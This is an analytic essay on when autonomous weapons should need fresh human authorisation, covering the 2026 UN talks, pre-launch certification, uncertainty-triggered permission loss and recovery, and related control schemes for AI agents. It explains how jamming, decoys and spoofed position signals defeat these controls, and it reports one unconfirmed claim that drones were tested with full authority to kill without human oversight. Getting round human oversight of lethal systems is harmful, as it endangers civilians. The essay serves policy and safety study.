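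The word order in "control and human judgment" may matter, because "human" clearly applies to the judgement but not necessarily to the control. A state could argue that software may exercise the control, although Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) takes the report to require both human control and human judgement. Earlier drafts referred to "human judgement and control". In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute article.

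Just before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that, in its view, one of the paragraphs on human judgement does not rule out autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including functions for self-protection and navigation. In the United Nations transcript, the chair also explains that a "specific group of targets" must be one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. A particular formation qualifies, but a category within which the weapon chooses its own targets does not. The American directive makes the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

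The report's definition also complicates area limits because it covers combinations of weapons and other technology "operating together". Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the components of such a combination may change from one attack to the next, as different sensors and computers find a target, check it and pass it to a weapon. If so, an order that limits where a particular aircraft may fly would also have to limit where the network may choose targets, whichever aircraft or launcher makes the strike.

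Several governments thought the final text too weak. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated on 3 September, one day before adoption. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening widely supported provisions, and notes that the final version no longer refers to design and development. That omission matters for limited missions because a commander can rely on a time limit only if engineers have built a dependable way to enforce it.

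Support for binding rules grew during 2026, although the published counts measure different things:

- In March, more than 70 states backed a binding standard of human control or judgement, according to the Lieber Institute article.
- In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention.
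- By early September, the number of supporting parties had reached 70, which is about 55 per cent of the 128.
- In November, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, as reported in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

These figures show support for a treaty, but not for any particular limit on a mission. Some of the 98 might want a new decision for every attack, while others might accept a bounded mission lasting days. Russia, by contrast, says existing law is sufficient and states should choose their own methods of control. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Türkiye opposes using the experts' work as a basis for a binding instrument.

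The convention's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, Reuters, 2026) reports the same outcome and attributes its weakness to Russia's opposition.

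Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that proposal was weakened on the final night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, the first had been changed to "elaborate" and the second had been removed. Løvold writes for a group that favours a treaty, but the account of the result matches the news reports.

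The experts' new mandate covers 2027 and 2028, so they can still propose limits on time, area and targets. The parties will decide only after the drafting whether the result should be binding. Until then, any maximum interval between authorisations will have to come from national policy or the commander's orders.

### When the facts change inside the limits

A weapon can stay within every limit and still attack on an outdated authorisation. The loitering weapon did this when it struck at minute 110, after all three premises had stopped being true. The two-hour limit would not have ended the mission until ten minutes later.

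A shorter limit would help. If the weapon needed a new decision every 15 minutes, the commander would decide again ten minutes after the families returned, five minutes after the crews left their vehicles and five minutes after the friendly vehicles crossed, all before the strike. But if the weapon had found its target at minute 102, it would have attacked two minutes after the crossing and three minutes before the next decision.

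This gap remains at any practical renewal interval. If a change is equally likely to happen at any point between two decisions, the authorisation will be out of date for half the interval, on average, before anyone can correct it. The average is 15 minutes with renewals every half-hour and seven and a half minutes with renewals every quarter-hour. Shorter intervals also mean more interruptions when nothing has changed.

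A new decision also helps only if the commander has new information. If the reconnaissance aircraft left soon after launch, the commander at minute 45 still has only the earlier picture of an empty village, and will probably renew the order on that basis. A rule for bounded missions should therefore require a new look at the target area along with the new decision, or make the weapon stop if nobody can observe the area.

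Another remedy is for the order to permit strikes only while the villages are empty and friendly vehicles remain west of the river. An observer or sensor would have to notice the farm trucks and suspend permission to strike, and the time limit would still apply in case they missed the trucks. If the commander cannot have the roads watched, the time limit is the only protection, and it has to be shorter than the families' drive home.

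## Decisions made and tested before the weapon is launched

A commander who renews an order without new information about the target area adds very little to the original decision. Some writers therefore think the human decision that matters comes early, while people still have time to study the target, test the weapon and take legal advice. They would settle as much as possible before launch and require few or no decisions afterwards.

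The case for making decisions before launch rests largely on the conditions in which people decide. A planning team can spend days on one target, but an operator mid-mission may have only seconds, with several other jobs to do. Each extra request for authorisation takes attention from those jobs and delays the strike. It also gives a hurried person another chance to stop a lawful attack or approve an unlawful one.

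### Certifying the target and the weapon

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues for making decisions early. She finds "meaningful human control" too vague, since it could mean launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away or watching it until impact. She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead.

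Under this proposal, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is lawful and sets out the conditions under which it remains so. Manufacturers and the military certify the weapon. Their tests must show that it identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people would in similar circumstances, and that it is well protected against hacking. Cummings would also end the policy that shields American weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

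Cummings takes the bombing of fixed targets as her model. Analysts and weapons specialists plan these missions days or weeks ahead, and a senior official approves the target after consulting lawyers. The pilot who drops the bomb did not choose or approve the target. The pilot can call off the attack if civilians appear, but must also fly the aircraft and watch for enemy missiles. She concludes that the most meaningful control comes at final approval. A Tomahawk cruise missile, which can hit a mapped building from over 1,000 miles away, already does the pilot's part of the job more accurately.

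Cummings accepts that only a small percentage of targets are fixed and well mapped. She wanted to keep human control for moving or unexpected targets because, in 2019, she considered image-recognition software too unreliable. That assessment is old, but her standard does not depend on it. She thinks militaries would be obliged to use a weapon that proved significantly better than people at finding moving targets.

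Testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one target in 1,000. The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

### The embassy in Belgrade

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. The attack killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings says the CIA supplied the coordinates, and blames faulty maps and a review process that failed to catch the error.

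Decisions made before launch should work best in a case like this, because the target was a building and the planners were not reacting to a sudden threat. Cummings concedes that people make mistakes at this stage, but argues that it is at least clear who is accountable. Her critics can reply that the system she recommends relies on the kind of planning and review that failed in Belgrade.

A late check probably would not have helped. A pilot asked to confirm the attack would have compared the bomb's coordinates with the order and found that they matched. Cummings notes that some weapons send back pictures until impact, which gives the pilot a brief chance to redirect them. But a picture would have helped only if the pilot could recognise the embassy, and that would have taken a correct map or some knowledge of the city. Planners with either could have caught the mistake before the aircraft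 took off.

The authorisation rested mainly on the belief that the coordinates marked a warehouse, which was false from the start, so the authorisation had not gone stale. Renewing the order every ten minutes on the same information would have repeated the commander's mistake each time. The planners needed a second, independent source for the building's location.

### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

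On 14 April 1994, US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. All 26 people on board died, including American, British, French and Turkish commanders. The fighter pilots had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds.

In this case there was a late human check. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) point out in *Out of the Loop* that the F-15 pilots made a close visual pass before they fired. They pair the case with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

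Cummings attributes many such mistakes to time pressure, which makes people less likely to weigh all the evidence. But one controller aboard an AWACS radar aircraft had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone, and another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the F-15s, did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

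A check with the person who had cleared the helicopters could have saved them, but a second look from the cockpit might have produced the same error. Better planning, such as giving the fighter pilots a list of all friendly flights, could also have helped. But flights change at short notice, and then pilots also need current information.

### When another check is worth having

The value of a second check depends on where its information comes from, as some invented figures show. Suppose planners prepare 1,000 targets, ten of which are wrong, and a review catches nine of the ten. A second check just before each strike might have a nine in ten chance of catching the remaining error, but only if it uses independent information. That would reduce the average number of wrong targets from one to 0.1. If the second check relies on the same faulty map as the review, it may catch none.

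If the second check also wrongly stops 2 per cent of the lawful strikes, the military loses about 20 of them. That loss may be acceptable if the check prevents an attack on an embassy, but not if the check cannot detect the error.

Late checks may also become a formality. The Lieber Institute article on the American position describes Israel's use of Lavender, which generated tens of thousands of potential human targets early in the Gaza war. Operators often spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, although the system had a reported error rate of 10 per cent. At that pace, one person could approve 180 targets an hour, of which about 18 would be wrong. A human approved each attack, but gave it less thought than a careful planning team would give a single order.

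### Directives written in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for military systems that will operate for a set period without human contact. It is the military equivalent of an advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt argues that if using an autonomous weapon is justified, the military should set out the justification in a document that a commander signs. She does not endorse any particular weapon.

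Devitt suggests nine contents, which each country would adapt:

- the system's capabilities and weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the types of mission it may carry out, and their limits
- legal obligations and other rules
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for each function, including the manufacturer
- safety procedures
- instructions for handling or retrieving a damaged system
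- the records it must keep for later review

The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, after many hours of simulation. Planners would slow down simulations of fast missions until they could examine each decision, and speed up simulations of slow ones until events came at a human pace. Devitt expects people to feel powerless when a system acts faster than they can follow, and perhaps to avoid intervening for fear of blame. When very little happens for a long time, their attention wanders.

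For example, a defensive weapon might make ten decisions in two seconds. If planners slowed this down a hundredfold, they would have 20 seconds for each decision. They could also run the loitering weapon's two-hour mission in 12 minutes, ten times faster. The families would return after three and a half minutes, the enemy crews would abandon their vehicles after seven, the commander's own vehicles would cross the river after ten, and the weapon would strike a minute later.

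A commander who saw this simulation would probably change the plan. The easiest change would be to keep friendly vehicles west of the river until the weapon's two hours were up, and this needs no new technology. Soldiers at a roadblock could stop the farm trucks or report them. Abandoned vehicles are harder to plan for because the weapon may not be able to distinguish them from vehicles with crews. The larger difficulty is that a simulation includes only the events somebody thought to put into it.

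Devitt herself warns that the medical model has a poor record. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but she cites a "wealth of evidence" that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life, and few conversations about future care are detailed enough to cover what happens. She says anyone planning to use autonomous systems in confusing and unpredictable conflicts should take this evidence seriously.

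Her partial answer is that a military can limit a machine to functions that the military can plan for, and that the machine will keep following its original order. This makes the weapon more predictable, but the commander may have good reasons to change the order and no way to reach the weapon. Medical directives also guide relatives and doctors, who can see the patient's current condition, but a weapon out of contact has nobody in that position.

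Devitt also argues that a directive is valid only if the person who signs it has the relevant facts. A patient who agrees to a treatment because of misleading information has not made a valid choice, and she applies the same reasoning to commanders. By that standard, the approval of the Belgrade strike was never valid, even if the people who gave it believed their maps were accurate.

### The legal case for deciding at launch

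Schmitt and Thurnher, two military lawyers who taught at the US Naval War College, accept that for the foreseeable future machines will not be able to make the subjective judgements the law requires, such as whether civilian harm is excessive. But they argue that people can make these judgements earlier, when they program the weapon and when a commander orders it into battle. They call the commander's order the "decisive juncture".

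In one of their examples, people set a limit before the mission on how much expected civilian harm destroying a tank would justify. They suggest that one civilian for one tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The weapon then estimates the harm from each possible strike and holds its fire if the estimate is above the limit, so it doesn't have to judge how much the tank is worth. If destroying a tank would not justify any civilian harm at that stage of the war, the commander should not use a weapon with this fixed limit.

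Supporters of the strict view would object that proportionality must be judged at the time of the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law cannot hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than weapons operated by people. Forces already attack targets beyond visual range, and some cruise missiles can fly up to 2,000 miles after launch.

However, they write that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to launch it generally becomes. For instance, planners may study when civilians usually enter an area, but those habits can change before the weapon attacks.

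Schmitt and Thurnher expect that people may be able to adjust some weapons remotely during a mission, for example after reports of displaced civilians. In the loitering example, someone could learn about the farm trucks at minute 35 and tighten the limits on civilian harm. This would be a human decision after launch but not re-authorisation, because the weapon would carry on under its old limits if nobody acted.

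### Planning as human judgement

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows early decisions. According to the Lieber Institute article, American delegates argued in 2026 that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters most, and that people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life. Lawyers review the weapon before it reaches the field, commanders set the limits of its mission, and operators monitor it and intervene when necessary. This position does not specify when people must exercise their judgement or how long it remains valid.

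Deveraux (2026) proposes a more definite standard in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph published by the US Army War College that does not represent official policy. Deveraux argues that the Pentagon pays too much attention to what an operator can do after activating a weapon, and would define human judgement across the whole process, using four "pillars".

| Pillar | Main proposals |
|---|---|
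| Certification | Train planners and operators, and test them in simulated missions |
| Authority | Decide which commanders may release each weapon, with higher approval for weapons that operate deep in enemy territory |
| Restrictions | Use a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, targets and time without human contact |
| Accountability | Investigate unintended engagements and share the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation safety |

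Deveraux's proposal on authority goes furthest. It would treat a trained and certified staff's planning of a lawful engagement as enough human judgement to launch the weapon. Under this standard, the loitering weapon's strike at minute 110 could involve enough judgement even though all three premises had failed. The checklist provides some protection by limiting how long a weapon may operate without human contact, but Deveraux leaves that limit to the planners of each mission.

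Deveraux's examples show how much would depend on the work done before launch. In one, weapons monitor a road that the enemy must use for supplies, and may attack when three or more vehicles appear together. A line of farm trucks bringing families home could meet that condition. Deveraux suggests elsewhere that policy could forbid attacks on wheeled military vehicles that are easily confused with civilian ones, but this rule would also protect many enemy supply trucks.

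In another example, weapons search enemy territory for command posts and long-range artillery. Deveraux accepts that many of these strikes would probably go unobserved. This weakens accountability, since investigators may have only the weapon's own records, if those survive.

The Lieber Institute article similarly warns that the flexible standard in American policy may become "more formal than substantive" without added safeguards such as minimum review procedures and stricter control of high-risk functions.

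### What planners cannot foresee

The main objection to deciding before launch is that no plan can anticipate everything that happens afterwards. Devitt quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who wrote that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan divided into phases nearly led British forces to disaster. A weapon out of contact cannot depart from a failing plan as soldiers can, because it can only follow the instructions it already has.

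The Belgrade bombing adds a different problem, because that plan was wrong before the mission began. Supporters of early decisions can fairly reply that a late check would often use the same data as the plan. This reply is strong for Belgrade but weaker for northern Iraq, where someone on the radar aircraft knew about the helicopters. It fails for the loitering weapon because the families returned to the village after launch, so anyone who looked there before the strike would have had information that the planners could not have had.

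Even when planners cannot know who will be in a village two hours later, they can set conditions under which the weapon must disengage or request guidance from a person. Schmitt and Thurnher describe programmed limits in this way.

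## A new decision whenever uncertainty rises

Some writers would require re-authorisation mainly when conditions change. On this view, a person should decide again when the evidence behind an authorisation weakens, however much time has passed. A person may have to decide three times within ten minutes if three things change, then not again for two hours if nothing else does.

For the loitering weapon in the earlier example, the first new decision would come at minute 35, when the families drive back to the village. This decision would happen only if a sensor or an observer notices the trucks and that information causes the system to stop. A time limit runs out whether or not anyone notices a change. The case for relying on evidence therefore depends on how well the weapon, or the people around it, can detect when the evidence has become unreliable.

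### What the uncertainty is about

The weapon may misidentify an object. An apparent enemy tank can be an inflatable decoy or one of the commander's own vehicles. Software can also classify an object correctly but miss an important fact about it, as when the crews abandon their vehicles at minute 70.

Even a confident identification of a tank does not show who else is present, because a camera trained on the tank captures little of the house behind it. According to GIGA (2026), a German research institute, the autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan do not reliably distinguish civilians from fighters in complicated urban settings.

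The weapon's own instruments may also be wrong. If the enemy broadcasts false satellite signals, the weapon may be four kilometres outside its search area while its software reports a position inside it. Safeguards that depend on position, such as a map of villages to avoid, are then useless.

Resolving each of these doubts requires different evidence. A second type of sensor might show what the object is, an aircraft watching the roads might show who is present, and a comparison with landmarks might reveal a navigation fault. If designers combined all three doubts into one uncertainty score, a very clear picture of a tank could keep the score low even when the weapon had no picture of the village.

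The need for a new decision depends on the possible harm as well as the amount of doubt. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a highly unpredictable weapon or component might be acceptable if its actual impact is negligible. For example, uncertainty about wind speed need not require a new decision from the commander unless the wind could carry the warhead into a house.

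### Tying each permission to its evidence

Oktenli (2026), an independent researcher, gives the most detailed version of this view in an August essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence supporting it fails, and regain it slowly ("Contract immediately, but recover deliberately").

Oktenli's permission states already have a rough equivalent for human crews. Air-defence units work under a weapons control status. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order, under "weapons tight" only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they have not identified as friendly. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay in The American Mind, argues that commanders should set the same statuses for autonomous weapons. Oktenli's permission states cover more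 kinds of action and can change during a mission without the commander announcing it.

In the first of the proposal's four parts, designers list what must currently be true before the weapon may take each kind of action, such as navigating, transmitting, tracking a target or attacking it. The loitering weapon might need only a working compass and altimeter to navigate. To attack, it might need a position accurate to 50 metres, two types of sensor that agree on the target, and a report on the villages from the last ten minutes. Lawyers and commanders would see this list before the weapon entered service.

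Designers then write separate rules for losing and regaining a permission. If a mandatory condition fails, the permission ends at once. Restoring it requires evidence that persists over time, independent confirmation, new operator input, or some combination of these, so one good camera frame after thirty seconds of corrupted ones should not be enough.

The third part ties the restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation data or the software version changes before the strike, the earlier approval no longer counts. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar mechanism for software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. The system gives an agent's permissions a new version number whenever they change, and checks any approval issued under an older one. The agent can keep the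 permissions whose evidence still holds and lose others even when only its surroundings have changed, as the loitering weapon's do when the village fills with people.

Finally, testers try to defeat the recovery rule by jamming the weapon and feeding it false signals. They plot its permission state throughout to see whether the permissions shrink when they should and whether they expand again too early. A Department of Defense testing manual already requires trials under electronic attack, but according to Oktenli, the department has not yet made the permission state over time a standard measurement.

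Oktenli builds on a recent essay in *Military Review*, a US Army journal, about fitting autonomous weapons into the army's targeting process. Under the essay's proposal, as Oktenli describes it, commanders would encode their target-selection standards and attack guidance in the weapon's engagement logic, supervise its performance continuously, and withdraw its delegated authority when the weapon becomes less reliable or conditions change. That withdrawal is a form of supervision if a commander has to make it, whereas Oktenli's weapon would lose its authority automatically. Oktenli also adds a rule for restoring authority, which the essay lacks.

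Under Oktenli's scheme, a weapon can regain permission to strike without a new human decision. If a minute of clean data is enough, the weapon resumes its original order. This seems acceptable after a brief navigation fault, because the commander's assumption that navigation would work is true again. It is much harder to accept when the doubt concerned civilians. The commander judged the strike on the assumption that the villages were empty, and if they no longer are, a person has to judge it again.

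Restored permission should also never exceed what the commander originally gave. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes this rule for software agents, whose permissions may rise and fall within a fixed limit that good performance cannot raise. A weapon that had correctly identified five tanks would still not be allowed to search for a sixth outside its rectangle.

### A data link that drops and returns

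Engineers use "hysteresis" to describe a system that switches at one threshold and switches back at another. A thermostat may turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. With a single threshold at 20, it could switch on and off every few seconds. A weapon might likewise lose permission to strike when its position error exceeds 50 metres, and regain it only when the error falls below 20 metres.

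*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for business software, explains the danger of rapid switching by citing a 1999 result by Hespanha and Morse. A system that alternates between several modes can become unstable even if every mode is stable by itself, but it remains stable if it stays in each mode long enough on average. Requiring a minimum gain before each switch is one way to produce that delay.

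When a data link is lost, the delay can be a waiting time. The weapon detects the loss when regular signals from its operator stop arriving, so "at once" in practice means within a few seconds. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running AI agents, describes a protocol of this kind by Deochake and colleagues, in which an agent's authority expires within a provable time limit once the program that granted it stops responding.

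Suppose the order for the loitering weapon allows strikes only while the data link works. The table compares two versions, starting 40 minutes into the flight. One regains permission to strike as soon as the link returns, while the other waits for 60 seconds of unbroken contact and then prompts its operator for permission.

| Time in flight | Data link | Weapon that recovers at once | Weapon that waits and asks |
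|---|---|---|---|
| 40:00 | Working | May strike | May strike |
| 40:10 | Drops | May not strike | May not strike |
| 40:25 | Returns | May strike | May not strike; count begins |
| 40:33 | Drops again | May not strike | May not strike; count goes back to zero |
| 40:50 | Returns | May strike | May not strike; count begins again |
| 41:50 | Still working | May strike | May not strike; asks the operator |
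| 42:10 | Still working | May strike | Operator sees families in the village and refuses |

The first weapon could have attacked during the eight seconds of contact after 40:25, too little time for anyone to study the village. Oktenli calls this kind of repeated switching "permission flapping".

The second weapon did better partly by luck. The families had been back since minute 35, so by minute 40 both weapons were flying on a stale authorisation. The link failure had nothing to do with the families, but it prompted someone to look again. If the link had not failed, neither weapon would have requested a new decision, unless the order also required recent information about the village.

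### When the enemy jams on purpose

An enemy who knows that a weapon loses permissions when its information gets worse can jam it continuously and move tanks in safety. Oktenli raises this objection and replies that the enemy is attacking sensors and radio links anyway. A weapon that keeps full authority under jamming is still affected by it, and is permitted to fire despite the added uncertainty.

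Oktenli proposes deciding before the mission what the weapon may still do in a degraded state. It could still navigate, sense, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. It could also attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors confirmed them, while other types would need fresh confirmation from outside.

This reply only partly succeeds. A weapon that follows a tank without attacking it gives the commander useful information, but the tank survives. Militaries also expect to lose contact often. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that drones operating without a constant live link have become fairly common in Ukraine. It also describes a test in which drones reportedly had full authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. That claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. In War on the Rocks,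 a US veteran of cyber and special operations writes that the need to act when cut off has been constant, while the amount of authority commanders delegated has varied.

How much of its authority to strike a weapon should lose when its communications link fails depends on what the link was for. If the link was the only way to know whether the villages were still empty, the weapon should not strike there without it. If the target is a warship far from other vessels and the weapon can verify it with its own sensors, losing the link may matter little. Supporters of this view have to accept that jamming would therefore protect the enemy most where civilians might be nearby.

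Slow recovery also lets an enemy block strikes with less jamming, a problem that Oktenli does not address. Oktenli warns that intermittent jamming can cost less than continuous jamming and be harder to locate, and that an enemy can exploit a weapon that recovers after one good sample. But if a weapon needs 60 unbroken seconds of good samples to recover, a one-second burst every 50 seconds would keep it from ever regaining permission to strike, although the jammer transmits only 2 per cent of the time. If the weapon recovered at once, the same bursts would block strikes for little more than the seconds they last.

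Designers could instead require good contact for 55 of the last 60 seconds. The jammer would then have to transmit for more than five seconds in every minute, which would make it easier to find. Designers could also let an operator who has had ten clear seconds of video restore the permission early. Oktenli argues against one recovery rule for all weapons, because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering weapon near civilians.

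### Sudden failures and slow ones

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a rule that set the permissions of simulated software agents according to a trust score. When trust fell abruptly, the rule cut permissions in the same time step. It also began restoring them 37.5 per cent sooner than a symmetrical rule, but a larger share of its later permission increases came while trust was still below the chosen threshold.

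The rule failed when trust declined gradually. The part that cuts permissions never activated, and the agents kept too much authority for most of the decline, longer than they did under the symmetrical rule. The paper suggests adding a fallback that responds to the level of trust.

A weapon could have the same weakness. If an enemy shifts the position the weapon receives from satellites by one metre per second, it will be three kilometres off course after 50 minutes without any sudden jump. A rule triggered only by jumps would miss this drift. Comparing the reported position with landmarks every few minutes would probably catch it.

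*GATE-DT* (2026) tested a similar scheme in an emulated online shop. The system cut permissions within 24 to 61 milliseconds of detecting a problem and took 56 to 118 seconds to restore them fully after the problem ended. It prevented about 2.2 unsafe actions for each additional legitimate action it held up.

A shop can easily accept that ratio because a held order usually means a late parcel, but holding a strike may let a tank reach the bridge. The experiments show that software can withdraw a permission almost instantly, but the times leave out the delay before a weapon detects that something is wrong, which is the main difficulty with the families in the village.

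### What 95 per cent confidence means

Recognition software usually produces a score for each of its categories. A standard formula, softmax, turns these scores into percentages that add up to 100. It raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Scores of 6 for an armoured vehicle, 3 for a lorry and 1 for a car become about 95 per cent, 5 per cent and less than 1 per cent.

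This calculation compares the categories with one another but does not test whether the object belongs to any of them. With only these three categories, the software has to classify a combine harvester as an armoured vehicle, a lorry or a car. If the scores are 6, 3 and 1, it will report 95 per cent confidence that the harvester is an armoured vehicle.

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the actual success rate. For example, about 95 per cent of the objects that the software identifies with 95 per cent confidence should be what it reported. Engineers can check this on test images, but the result holds only for objects and conditions like those in the test.

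A change in traffic can make a weapon's identifications far less trustworthy, even if its software stays the same. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, imagines a weapon that hunts armoured vehicles. In tests, it recognises 99 per cent of them but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it passes 90 armoured vehicles and ten buses, it will pick out about 89 of the vehicles and one bus, so about 99 per cent of its identifications are correct. If it passes ten armoured vehicles and 90 buses, it will pick out about ten vehicles and nine buses, so only about half are correct.

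Deception is an even harder problem. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors no longer recognise them as military objectives. If the test images included no tanks covered in tyres, good test results are no evidence of how the software will handle one.

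The weapon might also fail to request a new decision because its software is confident but wrong. If the software confidently classifies a tank as scrap, it won't trigger a request, and the weapon will fly on without anyone learning that it overlooked its target. The opposite mistake can kill people. An enemy might put a decoy tank beside a clinic in the hope that a strike on it would cause outrage. A more convincing decoy will make the software more confident, and so less likely to request a decision before the weapon strikes.

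Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the US Department of Defense lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust the algorithms in its weapons will be. Without such tools, a commander may have little basis for judging how far to trust a reported 95 per cent in a new place or against a new trick.

Designers can reduce the problem by using triggers other than the software's own confidence. A tank covered in tyres may look like scrap on camera while its engine still shows up on a heat sensor, and the weapon can request authorisation when the two sensors disagree. A separate check can measure how far an image lies from anything in the training data. This could flag the combine harvester, but probably not a good decoy, which is built to resemble a real tank.

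Triggers will miss some changes, so a weapon's authorisation should also have a time limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that triggers catch 80 per cent of important changes after one minute and miss the rest. On a two-hour mission with no other checks, a missed change lasts an hour on average, so the weapon spends an average of 12.8 minutes per change on a stale authorisation. With half-hourly renewals alone, the average is 15 minutes, and with both it is 3.8. Most of the remaining risk in this example comes from changes the triggers miss.

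### Machines that ask for help

In an earlier essay, from June 2026, Oktenli describes how a weapon could involve a person when uncertainty rises. The system can act, hand the decision to a person, hold, or abort. It hands over the decision when trust in its inputs drops or when the action it proposes does not match its own assessment. Before a high-stakes action, it pauses for a limited time and aborts if authorisation does not arrive. A strike near protected civilian infrastructure would always need a person's approval, however high the system's confidence.

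Oktenli would put this permission check outside the AI model, ideally in hardware that the model cannot control. Otherwise an enemy who deceived the model might also deceive the check. The separation works best for facts that the check can establish without the model, such as the time or the state of the radio link. If the check relies on the model to identify an object as a tank, the decoy beside the clinic will fool both.

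Devitt suggests a broader kind of alert, in which an autonomous vehicle's log could condense uneventful periods and draw a person's attention to change or ambiguity. How often a weapon sends requests depends on where its designers set the threshold for uncertainty. If it examines 200 objects in two hours and flags 20 as uncertain, its operator gets a request every six minutes on average. An operator with ten such weapons would get one every 36 seconds. The enemy can make requests more frequent by scattering ambiguous objects around the area. If designers adjust the threshold to reduce requests, the weapon will decide more of the doubtful cases without the operator.

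Asking an operator also helps only if they can tell something about the target that the software can't. An operator may recognise a tank covered in tyres at a glance, because people know what tyres are. But they may judge a blurred picture of a vehicle behind a barn no better than the software does. In that case, the weapon could fly round for another view or wait for a report from someone on the ground.

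### What the commander does not know

Even when a weapon identifies its target correctly, its commander may be uncertain about where, when and, in some cases, why it will strike. Trumbull's example is a weapon that loiters for 24 hours over 100 square miles in search of tanks. Civilians are unlikely to be near a tank in an open field where fighting is under way, but striking one as it drives through a town could kill many people. The weapon may identify the tank with equal confidence in both places, so a trigger for a new decision that depends only on target recognition would not distinguish between them. The commander needs the weapon to request authorisation or hold its fire when it reaches the town.

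Trumbull does not think this uncertainty makes such weapons unlawful. Under the law of war, decisions must be reasonable and made in good faith, based on the information that people have or should have. A commander may also be able to reduce the danger in advance, without making a new decision later. For the weapon that mistakes buses for armoured vehicles, Trumbull suggests flying it at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and keeping it 500 feet away from schools. A smaller warhead would limit the harm around a correctly identified target.

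These precautions are sensible, but they rest on new assumptions that can also fail. In a war, people may use school buses to flee at night. The 500-foot limit works only if the weapon knows its own position, which false satellite signals could prevent. Each precaution therefore adds a condition that the weapon or its operator has to keep checking.

### Software that changes after approval

McKee and Colclough's scenario continues with a software update that trains the weapon to recognise tanks with tyres on them. They think militaries may need to make such updates within hours, because the enemy will keep changing its methods. Under current US Army policy, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and a central office must carry out a new review. McKee and Colclough warn that this office cannot keep up. They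 propose letting lawyers in the field make preliminary reviews, and want the army to define when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a new legal review.

An update can also make an authorisation out of date. Suppose the commander approved a mission on the understanding that the weapon recognised ordinary tanks. The new version also accepts shapes partly hidden by tyres as tanks, so it might accept a farm trailer loaded with tyres. Under Oktenli's third rule, the change of version would cancel the authorisation, and the commander would need to know how the new version performed in tests before renewing it.

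Engineers can freeze a weapon's trained software before use or let it keep learning in the field. Blanchard and colleagues note that learning in the field may improve performance but also makes a weapon less predictable. Trumbull likewise treats it as a further source of uncertainty, because the weapon may alter its behaviour without human input.

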